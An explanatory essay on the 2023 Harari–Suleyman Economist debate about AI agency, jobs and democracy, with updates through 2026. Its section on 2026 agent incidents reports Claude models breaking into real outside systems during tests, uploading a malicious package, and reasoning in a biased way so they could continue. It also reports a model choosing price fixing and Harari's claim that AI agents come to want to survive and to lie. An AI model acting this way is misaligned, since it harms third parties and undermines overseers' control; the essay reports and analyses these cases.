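# The 2023 Economist debate between Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman on the future of AI

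## What was the debate, and what did each man bring to it?

The Economist's debate on the future of AI was a filmed conversation of about 46 minutes between the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and the British technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. It took place in London on 11 September 2023, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, moderated. The two men discussed how AI would affect work, politics and relations between states, and what governments and companies should do about it.

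The Economist released a short clip on 14 September. The full video, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), followed on Harari's YouTube channel on 17 September. It has more than 857,000 views there and links to a transcript on the magazine's site. The Economist (2023) also released the film in its "Newsmakers" series, which libraries can stream. Its summary of that edition lists the topics as AI's effect on the near future, ways to control AI, and whether AI could ever have agency.

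### The technology in September 2023

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. With enough training, it can answer questions, write essays and computer code, and keep up a conversation. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models famous, in November 2022, and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. When Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote *The Coming Wave*, the book Suleyman was promoting at the time of the debate, they reported that AI could recognise faces and objects almost perfectly, transcribe and translate speech, drive a car in some settings, and produce images, voices and coherent text from a short prompt. An AI wrote the first page or so of the book's prologue.

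Mostly, though, these systems returned some text or a picture in response to a user's typed request, then stopped. Suleyman told Minton Beddoes that the next generation would carry out sequences of actions over time, and much of the debate was about what would follow if he was right. Existing models were also limited by their reliability, and Suleyman wanted to keep them out of election campaigns, arguing that nobody could yet trust them to be stable.

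In the AI industry, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable AI models of its time, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 and a few rivals. The term has no exact cutoff. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably. Companies usually keep their frontier models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In the debate, these models were called "open source". The difference matters to regulators because a company can change or withdraw a model on its own servers, but no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

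Agency is the capacity to pursue one's own goals and make one's own decisions, rather than carry out someone else's. Engineers use "agent" in a weaker sense, to mean an AI system that takes a sequence of actions to complete a task. It might look up flights, compare prices and pay for a ticket. That alone does not give it agency in the fuller sense, because it is pursuing the user's goal.

### Suleyman and *The Coming Wave*

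Suleyman was 39 and had worked in AI for thirteen years. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman left Google in January 2022 and two months later co-founded Inflection AI, which trained its own large models and in May 2023 launched a chatbot called Pi, for "personal intelligence". He was Inflection's chief executive when he debated Harari; since March 2024 he has headed Microsoft AI.

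Random House published *The Coming Wave* in the United States on 5 September 2023, six days before the debate. In it, Suleyman and Bhaskar observe that almost every foundational invention has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then spread widely. They expect the same of AI and of synthetic biology, which designs new organisms and redesigns existing ones. They argue that these two technologies are especially hard to hold back because they serve almost any purpose, improve very quickly, let a small group do disproportionate damage, and are to some degree autonomous. States also compete for them, companies profit from them, and researchers publish their methods openly.

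Suleyman brought the term "containment" to the debate. He uses it to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and, if necessary, close down a technology through technical, social and legal mechanisms that work together. Minton Beddoes mentioned George Kennan, the American diplomat who gave the name to a Cold War policy against the Soviet Union. Suleyman applies it to a technology, whoever owns it.

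The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and Suleyman and Bhaskar present their thesis as a dilemma. If the new technologies spread unchecked, someone may sooner or later use them to cause a catastrophe, for instance with an engineered virus. If governments try to rule that out, they may need surveillance so extensive that it would itself be a dystopia. Suleyman and Bhaskar also think humanity cannot simply decline the technologies, because stagnant societies tend to collapse and because climate change, ageing populations and food supply all call for new tools. They look for a "narrow path" between the two outcomes and propose ten steps along it, from safeguards in the code to international treaties. It is hard to tell how confident they are in this path. They end the chapter by conceding that containment looks impossible but insisting that it "must be possible",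 and they leave the explanation of how for later.

Suleyman also thinks people in his position avoid the subject out of what he calls pessimism aversion, the refusal to look at an outcome because it is too dark. He admits to having shared it. He recalls warning a dozen technology founders and executives that "the pitchforks are coming" and getting blank stares. Publishers Weekly judged *The Coming Wave* (2023) a sober treatment of the dangers, but found its account of DeepMind's achievements self-serving in places.

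That complaint points to a difficulty with relying on Suleyman. He was warning the public about a technology that his own company was racing to build, and he had a book to sell. He had also been a director of The Economist Group since June 2019. Minton Beddoes disclosed this in her introduction, calling him "a fellow director on The Economist board", and added that at board meetings he pushed everyone to go faster. The magazine also devoted an episode of its science podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*, to his book and chose the book as one of its books of the year. Readers may fairly give his views less weight for these reasons. His tie to the magazine is hard to detect in the conversation itself. For example, when Suleyman offered adversarial testing as a safeguard, Minton Beddoes answered that nobody can test for everything in advance, and sided with Harari on the point.

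### Harari, the pause letter and the April essay

Harari teaches history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind published in English in 2014. He followed it with *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. He has no technical background in AI. When asked whether Suleyman's forecast was plausible, he replied that he came from outside the industry and could not say how likely it was. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, co-founded Sapienship, a company that produces educational and entertainment content and aims to draw public attention to the largest global problems. Harari therefore also had a stake in the debate, though a looser one than Suleyman's, because his books and his company both deal with these questions.

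Six months earlier, Harari had signed the best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They argued that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" while companies raced to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. They did not ask for a pause in other AI research.

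By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, and Harari was sixth on its list of prominent names. Reid Hoffman, Suleyman's co-founder at Inflection, dismissed it as virtue signalling. No pause followed, and the six months would have ended on 22 September, eleven days after the debate.

Harari's essay *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation* appeared in The Economist on 28 April 2023. He wrote that people had always feared machines would use physical force to kill, enslave or replace them, but that the danger now came from AI's ability to handle language. In the version republished by the Israeli site Ynetnews, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he says this matters because almost all human culture consists of language. People created human rights through stories and laws rather than inheriting them in their DNA, and they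 created gods through myths and scriptures. A machine that produces language well can therefore affect what holds societies together without needing robots.

Harari asked readers to imagine the 2024 American presidential race with tools that could mass-produce political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults. The followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, had gathered around anonymous online messages. As far as anyone knew, people had written those messages and bots had only helped to spread them, but future cults might revere texts that no human wrote. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on an economics website, rated this above "the usual Luddite scare". Harari's premise about language and culture is hard to dispute, but the next step in his argument is less certain. A machine that writes persuasive stories still has to find people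 who believe them, which may be difficult when many other stories compete for their attention. Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* that by July Harari was saying AI might destroy democracies by destroying trust, while dictatorships might "manage somehow".

Harari had also read and endorsed Suleyman's book, *The Coming Wave*. In his blurb, he called it "fascinating, well-written and important" and warned that the new technologies may destroy humanity if it manages them badly. The two men therefore came to London already agreeing on much of the problem.

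### The course of the conversation

Minton Beddoes firmly steered the conversation, which The Economist filmed. She first asked Suleyman to describe the world in 2028. He predicted that AI systems would carry out long practical tasks largely by themselves, and Harari replied that this would mean "the end of human-dominated history". Minton Beddoes, who called herself an optimist at heart, then asked about the benefits before the discussion went further into the dangers.

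She went through the risks in what she called an order of badness, starting with jobs, then liberal democracy, then the worry that the nation state is weakening just when people need it to hold AI companies to account. She then turned to remedies. Suleyman proposed testing, sharing safety findings and restricting some capabilities, and she pressed him on models that anyone can download and on the rivalry between the United States and China. Harari thought the rivalry was the biggest obstacle. He compared AI to an alien fleet due in five years, which a divided humanity could hardly contain. Suleyman objected to the comparison, which led to the sharpest exchange of the evening, over whether AI is a tool or something that could gain agency. Later Harari described a financial crash that AI might cause with instruments too complicated for any human to understand.

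The speakers spent very little time on human extinction, though many people in the field were then debating it. Minton Beddoes mentioned it as a parlour game among practitioners and moved on to what should be done. Harari set aside the scenario of a lethal virus and talked about finance instead.

At the end, she asked Suleyman why he kept building what he warned about. He answered that the wave was coming anyway and that he hoped to show, with Pi, that a company could build a safe AI product. He called Pi one of the safest systems in the world. She asked Harari whether humanity would come to regret the technology, and he said it might. He compared present AI to an amoeba that could become a Tyrannosaurus in perhaps twenty years. He said things would probably turn out well if people invested as much in developing their own minds as they did in AI, but he did not see that happening.

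Harari and Suleyman agreed on a lot. Both expected AI to bring very large benefits. Suleyman spoke of better health, faster scientific discovery and help with climate change. Harari accepted the same list, added higher living standards, and said that this promise was what made the technology so tempting. He feared that "the deal will not be worth it".

They also agreed that the outcome was still open, though they meant slightly different things by this. Harari said that no technology is deterministic and that people would remain in control for another five, ten or thirty years. Suleyman held that engineers choose a model's capabilities and the constraints around it. He thought AI would inevitably arrive and spread over several decades, but that the form it would take and the limits societies would set were still open.

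Suleyman was a chief executive in the industry that Harari had asked to stop, but they agreed more about regulation than one might expect. Harari wanted to ban bots that pose as humans, and Suleyman said that he was "completely with" him. Suleyman called for caution even if it delayed the benefits, and for licences and independent audits for companies that wanted to try the riskiest capabilities. Harari put less faith in fixed rules than in new public institutions with enough expertise and money to keep up with the companies. Shortly before the closing statements, Harari said that they "didn't agree about much", then backed Suleyman's view that Western countries should keep to their own rules even if others would not join them.

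## Is AI a tool or an agent?

Harari and Suleyman discussed agency briefly, but much of their debate depends on it. If AI is a tool, governments can concentrate on the people who make and use it, but rules for those people may not be enough if AI can pursue goals of its own. The two disagreed about whether AI is a tool or an agent, though both worked from Suleyman's forecast.

### The forecast for 2028

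When Minton Beddoes asked what the world would look like in 2028, Suleyman said that over the previous ten years machines had learned first to classify information, for example by labelling images and transcribing speech, and then to generate it. He expected planning to come next. Within five years, he said, the leading companies would train models "over 1,000 times larger" than GPT-4, and each tenfold increase in computing power tended to bring new abilities.

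Suleyman called a system that could plan and act in this way an artificial capable intelligence, or ACI, and proposed a test for it. Alan Turing's 1950 test covers only what a machine can say, since it tests whether the machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Suleyman thought language models had arguably passed it already. His "modern Turing test" gives an AI $100,000 and three months to build a product business. The AI has to research the market, work out what consumers might like, and produce images and manufacturing blueprints. It then contacts a manufacturer, negotiates a price and gets the product made. The supplier ships the goods straight to customers (drop shipping), and the AI collects the revenue.

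Suleyman thought it "quite likely" that by 2028 an ACI could do most of the task by itself, though "many tricky steps" would still be beyond it. It would phone people to negotiate, call on other AIs to organise a supply chain, and use software interfaces to exchange data with websites and databases. The forecast is hard to judge because an AI that completes nine steps out of ten may still have no business at the end, and Suleyman did not say in the debate how much profit would count as success. The test in his book is stricter, since the AI must turn the $100,000 into $1 million.

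### Harari's argument and Suleyman's reply

Harari took all of this as his premise. He argued that no earlier technology could make decisions or create ideas. President Truman, not the atom bomb, decided to bomb Hiroshima, and the printing press and radio only copied and spread the poems, novels and music that people had written. Suleyman was now describing a machine that would make decisions and create ideas independently, on a scale no human could match, and within five years would put those ideas into practice. Power would therefore move from humans to a non-human intelligence, which is what Harari meant by the end of "human-dominated history". He said that history would continue with somebody else in control, and that he was not necessarily predicting the destruction of humankind.

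Harari's account of earlier technology is a little too simple. A thermostat decides when to heat a room, and by 2023 computer programs had been buying and selling shares for decades. In 2016, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo surprised professional players with moves they considered original. Harari could fairly answer that these decisions and ideas were narrow. But then AI differs from earlier technology in degree, and he needs to say how much decision-making amounts to power. An office assistant makes hundreds of decisions a week without running the company. Power shifts when people stop checking the decisions, or rely on them too heavily to overrule them, and that depends on the people as much as on the machine.

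Later in the conversation, Harari compared AI to an alien fleet. The aliens may be nice, he said, and may even cure cancer and solve climate change, but we cannot be sure. The only difference, he said, was that these aliens were coming from the laboratory. Minton Beddoes pointed out that their creator, Suleyman, was sitting next to him.

Suleyman said it was unhelpful to describe AI as an alien, because an alien has agency by default, while AI systems would be "tools that we can apply in narrow settings". He had argued earlier that engineers choose a model's capabilities, which do not simply emerge. He had also said that AI systems are not autonomous by default, and that people should be very careful not to project intentions or agency onto them.

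Harari softened his claim, saying only that AIs would "potentially have agency", unlike a bomb or a printing press. But he asked how anyone could stop something more intelligent than themselves from developing agency. He thought preventing this would be very difficult, though not impossible.

Suleyman never quite answered Harari's point. Minton Beddoes pressed it on Harari's behalf, noting that AI systems had repeatedly surprised the people who built them. Suleyman agreed that the question was fair and said that some capabilities, including autonomy, should be ruled out for now. By proposing this policy for dealing with the danger, he also conceded that somebody could build an AI with agency, which is most of what Harari was claiming by this stage.

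Part of the trouble is that "agent" can mean a system that acts on someone else's goal, one that chooses its own goals, or one that has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. Suleyman predicted that AI would act on goals it was given, but denied that models would choose their own unless engineers made them do so. His warning about projection applies to interests too. Harari's main argument depends only on a machine being able to decide and act. His comparison of AI to an alien fleet also implies plans and wants that nobody on Earth gave it, and Suleyman was right to object to that. The comparison also suggests that AI is coming whatever people do, which Harari himself denied.

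However, Suleyman's own forecast weakens his reply. An AI given $100,000 and told to build a business has to decide what to sell, which supplier to trust and what to do when a delivery fails. Its user sets one goal, and the AI sets dozens of smaller ones to reach it. Running a business is hardly a "narrow setting". The smaller goals can also do harm when the main one is harmless, for instance if the AI decides that misleading the customer is the quickest way to make a sale. Suleyman could correctly reply that a human still chose the main goal. That rules out the alien fleet, but it is much less reassuring than the word "tool" suggests.

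### How the forecast has held up

The thousandfold growth is the easiest part to check. OpenAI has not published the computing power it used for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is about 2×10^25 operations. A thousand times that is 2×10^28. (Suleyman said "larger", which might also refer to a model's number of parameters, but he went straight on to talk about tenfold steps in computing power.)

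In December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company as adding that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure covers all stages of training. The sum is then short:

10^26 ÷ (2×10^25) = 5

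Most Claude models of 2026 therefore used at most five times as much computing power as GPT-4. Suleyman had forecast three tenfold increases, so these models would have needed at least 200 times more computing power to match his forecast. However, Anthropic's largest models may have used more than the others, as a commenter on the LessWrong post points out, and other companies may train on a bigger scale. Suleyman's deadline is also still more than a year away.

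Yet models became far more capable over the same period, largely because companies changed how they train them. In the first stage, pretraining, the "loss" measures how badly a model predicts text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever worked. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. He was responding to an OpenAI proposal to use loss as a measure for slowing AI development.

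*Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, takes the figures below from his article. They compare loss with a score on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
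| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss with its own code, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with the same loss. Both o1 and o3 also beat GPT-4.5 on the index, although GPT-4.5 was the best of the OpenAI models at predicting text.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if companies don't train much larger models.

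Progress had already sped up. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not seen. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, and the researchers attribute it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Suleyman roughly predicted what AI would be able to do, but so far he has been wrong about how it would gain those abilities.

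Evidence on the modern Turing test is patchier. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses. Running an office shop is much simpler than designing a product and getting a factory to make it, but these models are also old now. With more than a year to go, Suleyman's forecast that AI could do the "majority of that task" looks fairly safe.

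Anthropic reports that in a later business test, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices, a practice it had earlier described as unethical. It chose this bad way to pursue its goal without being told to break the rules, which is the weakness in Suleyman's description of AI as a "tool".

### The agent incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open. The models worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 got past several obstacles to open an account at a public software library and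 uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed.

The models certainly acted over many steps and chose their own methods, including harmful ones, but they did not choose their own goals. Anthropic found that they kept trying to solve the exercise throughout, showed no sign of having any other goal, and did not try to hide what they were doing. In some cases they tried to stop the task.

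Anthropic identified two faults in the models. They were reckless, in that they were willing to continue a task even if it could do harm, and their reasoning was biased, in that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. To examine this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might cause harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so the lower rate may not hold in the real world.

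Harari could cite the Mythos 5 case as a machine making bad decisions by itself for many hours. Suleyman could answer that the machine had no aim of its own. But the incidents are awkward for his claim that engineers build capabilities in and that they do not just emerge. Anthropic searched its training and could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Adding more alignment training did reduce biased reasoning on a separate test, so its engineers had some influence, but with much less precision than Suleyman hoped for.

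His warning against projecting human qualities onto models has aged better. In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, a claim that appeared repeatedly in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew this explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Treating the models' words like a person's honest report had made their conduct look more innocent. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

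A sceptic can accept all of this. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the fear of AI coming alive and rising up against humanity was "complete and absolute nonsense". He rejects the idea that AI has interests and will resent how people treat it. But while he compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but cannot bite, he thinks agents can do harm, and he worries about cybersecurity and about who is liable when a product does damage. The break-ins in these incidents were real, though they involved no such interests or resentment.

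### What the two men have said since

Harari has since dropped the "potentially" he used in 2023. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent" (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. He also claimed that the previous four years had shown that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", and that anything that wants to survive learns to lie.

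Harari offered no evidence for this will to survive, and the claim is the weakest part of his speech. A model that resists being switched off in a test may be trying to complete its task, as the Claude models were when they continued with theirs. Harari was more careful about feelings, saying there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, however well they describe love.

Harari also offered a better comparison than the alien fleet. He told a story, which he called part myth and part history, about Vortigern, king of the Britons, who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. This comparison answers one of Suleyman's objections, because people bring in AI to do a job, as Vortigern did with the mercenaries. But the Anglo-Saxons already wanted land and wealth when they arrived,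 so Harari still has to answer Suleyman's other objection by explaining where an AI would get such wants.

Harari's strongest argument at Davos was about legal personhood. The law already treats companies as legal persons, which can own property and go to court, and New Zealand has given the same status to rivers. In practice, humans make the decisions for both. Harari argued that AIs would soon be able to manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a corporation with no human executives or shareholders. This is close to Suleyman's modern Turing test, but without a human investor. Governments would have to decide whether to allow this even if AIs had no feelings and no goals beyond their instructions, since an AI would need neither to hold such power.

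In August 2026 Harari talked to Minton Beddoes again. In the Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he says that AI will take over within ten years if its development keeps accelerating. In 2023 he had said humans would be in control for another five, ten or thirty years. He still does not think a takeover is inevitable, and he calls it irresponsible for powerful people such as Elon Musk to say that it is. That criticism might also apply to Suleyman, who ended the 2023 debate by calling the coming wave inevitable. By October Harari was warning of something worse than human tyranny, and The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "Fascism is still human".

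Suleyman has been less consistent. In a TED talk in April 2024, seven months after he had objected to Harari's alien metaphor, he suggested that people think of AI as something like "a new digital species". He asked his audience not to take this too literally, but it is still a strange metaphor for someone who had warned against projecting agency onto models, and it is close to Harari's.

Suleyman later moved back toward seeing AI as a tool. In an August 2025 essay he warned about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness without having it. He feared that people would come to believe these systems were conscious and campaign for their rights, and he urged companies to build AI for people and not to make it a person. That November, at Microsoft, he announced a programme for what he calls humanist superintelligence, which is very capable AI that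 serves humanity, works within limits and does not have a high degree of autonomy. In 2023 he had said that AI was not autonomous by default, but he now presented limited autonomy as something a company has to choose and work for, a position that is easier to defend.

Harari and Suleyman have come to hold similar views on the legal status of AI. Harari warned at Davos about AI systems as legal persons because they can act, while Suleyman fears that they will seem to have feelings.

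Microsoft published a second conversation between Harari and Suleyman on 18 November 2026, in a magazine issue on abundance and scarcity. The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) describes its subject as a future of "vastly greater intelligence" and whether this will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

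## What could AI do to jobs, democracy and the financial system?

Minton Beddoes began with jobs because she thought they were perhaps a less serious risk than the others on her list. An economist by training, she told Harari and Suleyman that no technology had ever destroyed work as a whole. People who expect that to happen often assume that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out, a mistake economists call the lump of labour fallacy.

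### What the two men said about jobs

Suleyman broadly agreed with her. He expected no significant threat to jobs over 10 to 20 years, because there would be "plenty of work", but he would not guess about the next 30 to 50 years. He said people had thought four years earlier that AI would never be creative, and two years earlier that it would never manage empathy, yet models now did both very well. He expected AI to make workers faster and more accurate for some time, but could not name a skill that would always remain human.

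He also doubted that full employment was worth aiming for. People built civilisation to reduce suffering, he said, and many of them have tiring, dull jobs. He wanted societies to capture the value AI creates and then think about redistributing it, with taxes to manage the transition. He added that the world needed such tools because population growth was about to "explode". In fact, the United Nations expects the population to grow by about a quarter and peak in the 2080s.

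Earlier in the debate, Suleyman had used farming as a model for what AI would do. He said a kilo of grain took 50 times as much labour a century ago as it does now. The comparison supports his optimism, since the grandchildren of farm workers found other work. But that shift took several generations, and Suleyman was predicting changes within five years.

Harari agreed that a world without jobs was unlikely in the next few decades, but he feared the transition and reminded the audience that Hitler rose to power after three years of 25% unemployment. That figure is roughly right, since German unemployment was about 15% in 1930, 23% in 1931 and 30% in 1932, an average of 23%. It is less clear that the unemployed put Hitler in power. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that the Nazis did best among people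 whom the Depression had hurt but who were unlikely to lose a job, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. The United States also had about 25% unemployment in 1933 and remained a democracy. None of this refutes Harari's worry, but unemployment figures may be a poor guide to the political danger if the angriest voters still have work.

Harari worried even more about where the jobs would be. He imagined California needing many more engineers and yoga trainers while Guatemala and Pakistan needed no textile workers. He thought AI would create immense wealth, but he did not expect the US government to tax Californian companies to retrain people in Pakistan. Suleyman did not reply, because Minton Beddoes used the point to move on to politics. US policy has since gone in the direction Harari expected, and in July 2025 the government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency.

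### Suleyman's 18 months

In February 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, gave the Financial Times a forecast that sounded very different. He spoke of the work that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer, and said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him at more length than Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, a Fortune article whose headline made the broader claim of "all white-collar work".

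In June, the host of the podcast Decoder asked Suleyman whether lawyers would still have jobs a year later. In that episode, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman insisted that he had said tasks, such as sending an email or putting together a PowerPoint. He argued that a role can survive when AI takes over many of its tasks, and that people will spend more time on judgment. The host objected that Suleyman's original sentence listed whole professions and didn't distinguish them from tasks. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated the interview as a retraction.

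That is unfair to Suleyman, who did say "tasks". But the distinction is less reassuring than he suggests. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a law firm. The firm can then handle the same cases with a fifth of its lawyers, or five times as many cases with all of them. The outcome depends on how many more cases clients bring once legal work is cheaper. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two similar effects in its model of companies that adopt AI. The change in productivity across the whole company can raise demand for everyone who works there, while the change in the tasks left for each type of worker can lower demand for some of them.

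Suleyman said in 2023 that there would be plenty of work. He was counting on productivity and demand, but gave no argument for this. In June 2026 he told Decoder that AI would automate more and more "tasks, jobs, roles", whether that took a few years or 20.

He has also loosened the forecast. At a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, he said models would outperform humans on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

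### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used its monthly records of individual workers up to September 2025. The study compared occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, with less exposed ones, and adjusted for anything that affected a whole company at once. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The job losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. Pay changed little.

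Because this decline is relative, the gap would also be about 16% if exposed jobs for young people shrank by 8% while other jobs grew by 10%. In August 2026 the same economists updated their figures in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They found no widespread displacement, but the gap had grown to 19%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The pattern weakens when they control for education and is stronger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

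Other economists have found the change mainly in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs any faster than before. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that companies in France had cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as the rest. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States more than it is raising unemployment.

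Some researchers have found no clear effect on jobs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to study graduates in June, July and August 2026, when several business leaders had expected unemployment to jump. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October.

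These results conflict less than they seem to. Recent graduates include nurses and teachers as well as programmers, so a drop in a few occupations might not show up in the average for the whole group. The ADP sample may also exaggerate the effect, as the analysts who used it partly acknowledge.

Layoffs due to AI look rare. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had won a promotion or other advancement because of it. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and a survey like this cannot count people a company never hired. AI layoffs also look rare in employers' own statements for 2025. According to Angelo, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed about 55,000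 American job cuts to AI that year.

Suleyman's forecast for the total number of jobs has held so far, though only three of the 10 to 20 years it covers have passed. Harari was right to consider which workers would be hurt, but he was thinking of textile workers in poor countries, and these studies found the harm among young office workers in rich ones. Payroll records from the United States and France would not show job losses in Pakistan. However, language models cannot sew, and his argument about geography probably fits call centres in the Philippines or outsourced programming in India better, because those countries sell the kind of work that AI now does well.

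### Democracy as a conversation

Harari said that hunter-gatherer tribes and city-states such as Athens governed themselves democratically, but that he knew of no country of millions that did so before the 19th century. He argued that this was because democracy is a conversation, and millions of people spread over a large territory could not hold one before newspapers, the telegraph, radio and television. If modern democracy depends on a particular information technology, it may not survive a change in that technology.

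His dates are slightly off. The United States held national elections in the 1790s with about four million people, although most of them could not vote. But it also had newspapers, which Congress helped to spread through cheap postage, so the example still fits his explanation. A bigger problem is that Hitler and Stalin used radio too, which shows that mass communication is not enough for a large democracy, even if it is necessary.

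Harari said that people in the Middle Ages could not hold a national conversation because they had no way to reach each other, and that people may now lose the ability again because they cannot trust each other. If bots that pose as humans flood the internet, nobody will know whether they are talking to a person or whether a video is real. He compared this to counterfeit money, which people have always been able to make and which governments outlawed with very strict laws to protect trust in the currency. Now that companies can make "fake people", he wanted governments to ban those too.

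Suleyman replied that over 30 years the internet had let hundreds of millions of people publish their views without going through a newspaper, and that many had feared this would destroy trust in the established media. He admitted there had been turmoil, but he thought societies had "adapted incredibly well" and would get better at spotting nonsense with each new wave.

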